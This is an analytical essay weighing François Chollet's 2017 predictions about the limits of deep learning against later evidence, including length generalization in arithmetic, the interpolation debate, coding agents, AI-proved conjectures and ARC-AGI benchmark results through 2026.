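Chollet doesn't name a model, a test or a length for the numbers, although his example has four digits. For short sums, the figure was already out of date. Llama3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, got 98% of two-digit sums right in a single pass, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger and can write out the carries. A fair test of those models would switch off outside tools and report accuracy for each number length, with and without written steps. Chollet's weaker claim, that accuracy stops short of 100%, fits all three models that Kantamneni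 and Tegmark tested. His explanation fits less well. A network can carry with two ReLU units, so any errors come from the weights that training produced.

### How much data is enough

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2019, Chollet said there are "no hard limitations" on what a deep network can learn, provided that it is flexible enough and its training data densely sample the inputs and outputs. He added that a dense sample could mean anything from 10,000 examples to "trillions and trillions". Swell AI's *Transcript for François Chollet*, which separates the speakers, attributes the "no hard limitations" remark to him rather than Fridman.

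This is difficult to reconcile with the first Keras Blog essay, in which Chollet wrote that reasoning was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...". The two are consistent only if he meant any amount of data that people could actually collect. There are about 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers. On that reading, his objection is about efficiency, because networks could learn to add or to reason but would need impossibly many examples. That is more defensible than the claim that most programs can't be expressed as networks, which the 2025 edition nevertheless repeats.

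The efficiency claim is easy to test by training a network on short inputs and then trying it on inputs much longer than any in the training set. Ordinary transformers often fail this test. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), they struggle to extend even binary addition to longer numbers unless the input includes hints that mark matching digits. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports tests on sequences twice as long as any in training. When models were trained only on final answers, none of the scores it lists exceeded 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance.

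*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture that transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on when a short program in RASP can do the task. RASP is a small programming language that imitates a transformer's operations. If the conjecture is right, training succeeds when the rule happens to suit the network's design.

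A network with a different design has gone much further. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns by gradient descent from short worked examples and calculates one step at a time. After training on numbers of at most five digits, several versions added numbers of 5,000 digits and multiplied numbers of 1,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried. Some of these calculations took tens of millions of steps. Other rules fit the training examples equally well, so the examples alone did not determine this result.

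However, success varied with the training schedule, and one variant could not learn even small sets of decimal sums. An earlier paper on this approach, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), found that longer training improved performance on longer numbers, but in the 2026 experiments extra training did not always help.

The number of five-digit sums is a tiny fraction of the number of 5,000-digit sums, so dense sampling of whole problems was unnecessary. But Chollet can reasonably reply that adding one column involves only two digits and a carry, which makes 200 possible cases, and a modest set of short sums can cover them all. Each step then stays close to the training data, and the loop repeats it for every column. Local generalization inside a loop can therefore solve problems far outside the training data, provided they need the same steps.

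### What would count as more than interpolation

Chollet's claim that networks only interpolate faces a mathematical objection in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, then all at Facebook's parent company. Under the paper's strict definition, a new point counts as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, two points enclose everything between them, but the number of points needed to enclose most new ones grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

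A new image can lie in the hull only if each of its 784 pixels falls between the lowest and highest values that pixel took in training. As a rough estimate, if pixels varied independently and there were 1,000 training images, the chance would be 999/1001 for one pixel and about 0.21 for all 784. At least 79% of new images would therefore fall outside the hull. The true share would be higher, because the hull is much smaller than the box defined by these pixel ranges. Balestriero and colleagues argued that above about 100 dimensions new points almost never fall inside. Since networks handle many such points well, they concluded that this kind of interpolation is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes.

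Chollet uses "interpolation" in a different sense. He writes in his textbook that networks generalize through "interpolation on a manifold", where the manifold is a curved surface that they learn from the data. For example, a new point on a circle always lies outside the convex hull of the other points on it, but it sits between two neighbors along the curve. The 2021 result therefore does not refute his claim.

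But nobody sees the learned manifold in advance, so after any success a defender of Chollet's definition can say that the network must have learned one on which the new case lay between old ones. Even the clock method for addition fits this description. To make his claim testable, Chollet has to say beforehand which cases are too far from the training data.

Chollet comes closest to a testable claim in the 2025 edition, where he says that deep learning models cannot, on their own, put together brand-new programs while solving a problem. A network with frozen weights would be a counterexample if it worked out a rule from a few examples and applied it correctly, when neither the rule nor a close variant was in its training data. But in *francois chollet on the limitations of llms in reasoning*, he makes an exception for models that run inside a search loop. If a chain of thought counts as such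 a loop, his claim covers only networks that answer in a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal have already proved a limit on those. If it doesn't, a language model that reasons its way to a new rule would be evidence against him.

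## How the 2017 predictions turned out

### Software from a description

Chollet's most specific prediction was that deep learning could not turn a description of software into a working codebase, even with millions of examples to learn from. By 2026 programmers were giving such descriptions to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model running inside a harness, which is software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts so it can write code, run it and fix errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

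The figure counts only who wrote the code. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, and the company has an interest in promoting its product. Even so, programming is hardly out of reach for a system that writes 90% of a software company's code.

Chollet's narrow prediction is still defensible, because he ruled out only a single mapping from description to code, and an agent works in a loop. His broader claim that programming was beyond deep learning is harder to defend, because the network inside the loop writes the code. The rest of the agent mostly runs that code and returns the error messages.

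### Mathematics and planning

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

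By July another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, closed loops can be chosen so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since each edge borders two faces. The same model had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which takes a lot of long-term planning, an ability Chollet had considered beyond deep learning.

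Nobody had proved either result before, so the models could not have retrieved a proof from their training data. They may have combined techniques already known to mathematicians, but Chollet can't dismiss the results on that ground, because the 2025 edition of Deep Learning with Python describes intelligence as the ability to recombine known abstractions to deal with something new.

Mathematics does not test the other half of his claim, about the scientific method, because proofs don't require experiments. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, described below, come closer to testing it.

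### Program synthesis by another route

In 2017 Chollet expected program synthesis to "take off in a big way". He also expected generating networks with built-in loops to be easier than generating source code. Program synthesis did take off, but mainly because language models learned to write ordinary source code.

Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles gives three or four pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) outlines the early attempts to solve these puzzles with programs. Ryan Greenblatt used the language model GPT-4o to generate many Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced every example. A later system, SOAR, also trained its language model on records of its own searches. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that SOAR solved up to 52% of the first version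 of ARC-AGI without a human-designed puzzle language.

A program can fit every example and still be wrong on a new case, as in the telephone-number example, so newer systems add further checks. The company Poetiq's system has GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, fixes errors and combines several independent attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

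*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes an evolutionary program search that uses no neural network. The search solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This supports Chollet's view that program search and neural networks complement each other, but systems built on language models scored far higher by the end of 2026.

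The rest of his 2017 plan has fared worse. The genetic search he suggested for assembling whole models has not replaced gradient descent for training networks, and machines have not taken over the design of network architectures. Chollet complains in the 2025 edition that the leading models still use the transformer. He nevertheless remains committed to program synthesis. In January 2025, after leaving Google, he and Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, founded the research lab Ndea to combine it with deep learning.

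### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

Chollet gave each ARC-AGI puzzle its own rule so that solvers could not succeed by memorizing answers. By his account, base models grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but their score on the benchmark's first version rose only from 0% to around 10%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* defines a base model as one that answers in a single attempt without extended reasoning.

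This result is Chollet's best evidence against scale alone, but he makes the gap between people and models look wider than it was by telling readers they would "easily score above 95%". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average person scores 76%, and the benchmark's human baseline of 100% means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. Even so, 10% is a low score after a 50,000-fold increase in scale.

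Scores rose sharply once systems began to work on each puzzle during the test, as all the top entries in the 2024 competition did. That December, OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 76% on the first version's Semi-Private set at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000 per puzzle. Semi-Private puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to commercial models for testing, whereas competition entries run offline on a separate Private set.

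ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning. o3 at medium effort scored 3.0% on the Semi-Private set, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores under 5% as noise. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% on the Private set at about 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and a list of allowed actions, with no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, so a system that wins but uses too many actions loses points. The best model on the Semi-Private games scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, as Zeng, Wang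 and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's July score on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it off, the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

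Both sides had a point. A person playing a game remembers earlier moves, so a test that erases them measures an odd kind of intelligence. But if each company brings its own software, nobody can tell how much of the score belongs to the model. ARC Prize has since reported results for two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves. The table compares the same models in different harnesses:

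| Model | Simpler harness | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 85.1% (writes and tests programs) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Semi-Private games | 62.7% (standard) | 99.9% (provider adapter) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% (standard) | 97.5% (provider adapter) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard) | 100% (provider adapter) |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other two pairs. GPT-6 Astra's higher score cost less than its lower one, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

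On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning its moves. ARC Prize calls these notes "symbolic world models". In 2017 Chollet had said that deep networks lacked the abstract models of the world that people have. Finding a game's rules by experiment is also a small-scale version of the scientific method.

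Whether this is extreme generalization depends on what the model was trained on. A model can't memorize the answers to unpublished games, but a company can still train it on the public games or on similar ones it builds. The ability is uneven in smaller models. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games.

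ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the Private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal reports. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. An average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet had objected that o3 was too expensive to count as intelligent, and the 2026 entries largely meet that objection. Competition rules bar systems from using the internet, so they cannot call models such as GPT or Claude. ARC Prize's leaderboard page lists a competition budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. On that budget, Chen's system worked on harder puzzles than o3 had and still beat o3's best score, at a cost per puzzle tens of thousands of times lower.

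ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is supposed to test whether systems can invent new ideas as well as apply existing ones.

### Who was right about the cause

Chollet credits test-time adaptation for the progress since 2024. In the 2025 edition, this means either training some of a model's weights on the puzzle's examples or searching for a solution during the test. The search can go through possible programs or through steps of reasoning in ordinary language. ARC Prize (2025) similarly credits reasoning systems for progress in 2024 and "refinement loops", which repeatedly improve an answer, for progress in 2025.

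This definition is broad enough to include every model that writes a chain of thought, so almost any success on ARC-AGI now counts in Chollet's favor. It also covers much of what Sutskever proposed in 2018 as an extension of deep learning. Chollet can fairly say that base models made little progress on his puzzles until companies changed how they used them. But the base models answered in a single attempt, so their low scores don't show what the same networks could do if given more steps to work through each puzzle.

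Defenders of deep learning reply that the new systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, now with reinforcement learning as well. Better networks do make a large difference. With the same program-writing harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 50.2%. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% without that harness, so its higher score depended on both the network and the harness.

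Tufa Labs won a prize at the midyear milestone of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with an agent that wrote code, and later won the competition with a score of 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its milestone result to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-built tools made its results worse. This is close to Sutton's warning against building in human ideas, though Chollet might have claimed the code-writing agent as a success for program search.

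The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, is a good test case. It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on competition hardware without internet access. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the outputs. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

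The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test its guesses about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after earlier text has dropped out of the model's working memory.

Much of this resembles the second Keras Blog essay. Chollet wanted systems that could search for programs, reuse parts of them and store information on disk. The agents do all of this, although they do not build the permanent library he imagined all systems sharing.

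Chollet was less accurate about what would run the search. A language model generates the programs and uses the test results to revise them. Gradient descent trained that model, and one of the entries selected for each competition track uses weights improved by reinforcement learning. As Chollet said, a Python program has no slope for gradient descent to follow, but gradient descent can train the network that writes the program.

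Frieder concludes that the scores came from many design and training choices rather than any single component. Measuring their contributions more precisely would require two more tests, one of the same model without the ability to run its programs and one of a weaker model in the same harness.

Small networks complicate both explanations. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Without writing any programs, the network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, more than four times the score Chollet gives for the largest base models.

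This result shows that a good part of the first benchmark can be solved without scale or an explicit search for programs. It fits Chollet's emphasis on adaptation, but the method adapts by ordinary gradient descent on very little data. It scored only 7% on the second version of the benchmark, and Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation.

The evidence favors Chollet's view that work is needed at test time, but it supports his opponents on what kind of system can do it. A general-purpose network turned out to be good at guiding the search for programs, so much of the specialized machinery he expected was not needed.

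### What Chollet changed in the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition of the textbook keeps most of the 2017 argument, including the examples of the rocket, the dangerous city and the panda. It adds a comparison between a trained network and a static database, which can only retrieve what it has stored. Chollet says the problems he pointed out in 2017 have persisted even though models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude.

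The chapter no longer includes the product-description example. Chollet has also softened his claim about sorting. He now says that training a network to sort five numbers is "not impossible" with the right architecture, but that it takes huge amounts of data, the network still makes occasional errors, and sorting ten numbers requires training again. He also concedes that embedding discrete programs in a continuous manifold could allow reasoning to some extent, just as one can draw a smooth curve through any set of points. This is in some tension with the same chapter's claim that most programs can't be expressed as deep learning models.

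Chollet's largest concession is about o3, which he calls the first AI model to show "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He reconciles this with his earlier argument by treating o3 as a product of test-time adaptation rather than of deep learning alone. He also says its scores fell to the "low double digits" on ARC-AGI-2, although the benchmark's paper gives 3.0% for o3 at medium effort.

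Some of the chapter went out of date within about a year. Chollet wrote that solving ARC-AGI-2 would take "something beyond current TTA [test-time adaptation] techniques". But Frieder's system still writes programs, tests them and revises its answers, much as earlier systems did, with a stronger model. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The chapter also says that program synthesis can produce only very short programs. That was true of the blind search through possible programs that Chollet describes, but not of coding agents. He called the field "very niche" and expected it to take off over "the next few decades", and he expected more research on learned guidance for the search over the next 10 to 20 years. His 2017 forecast, that the wave of interest would come within a few years, proved closer.
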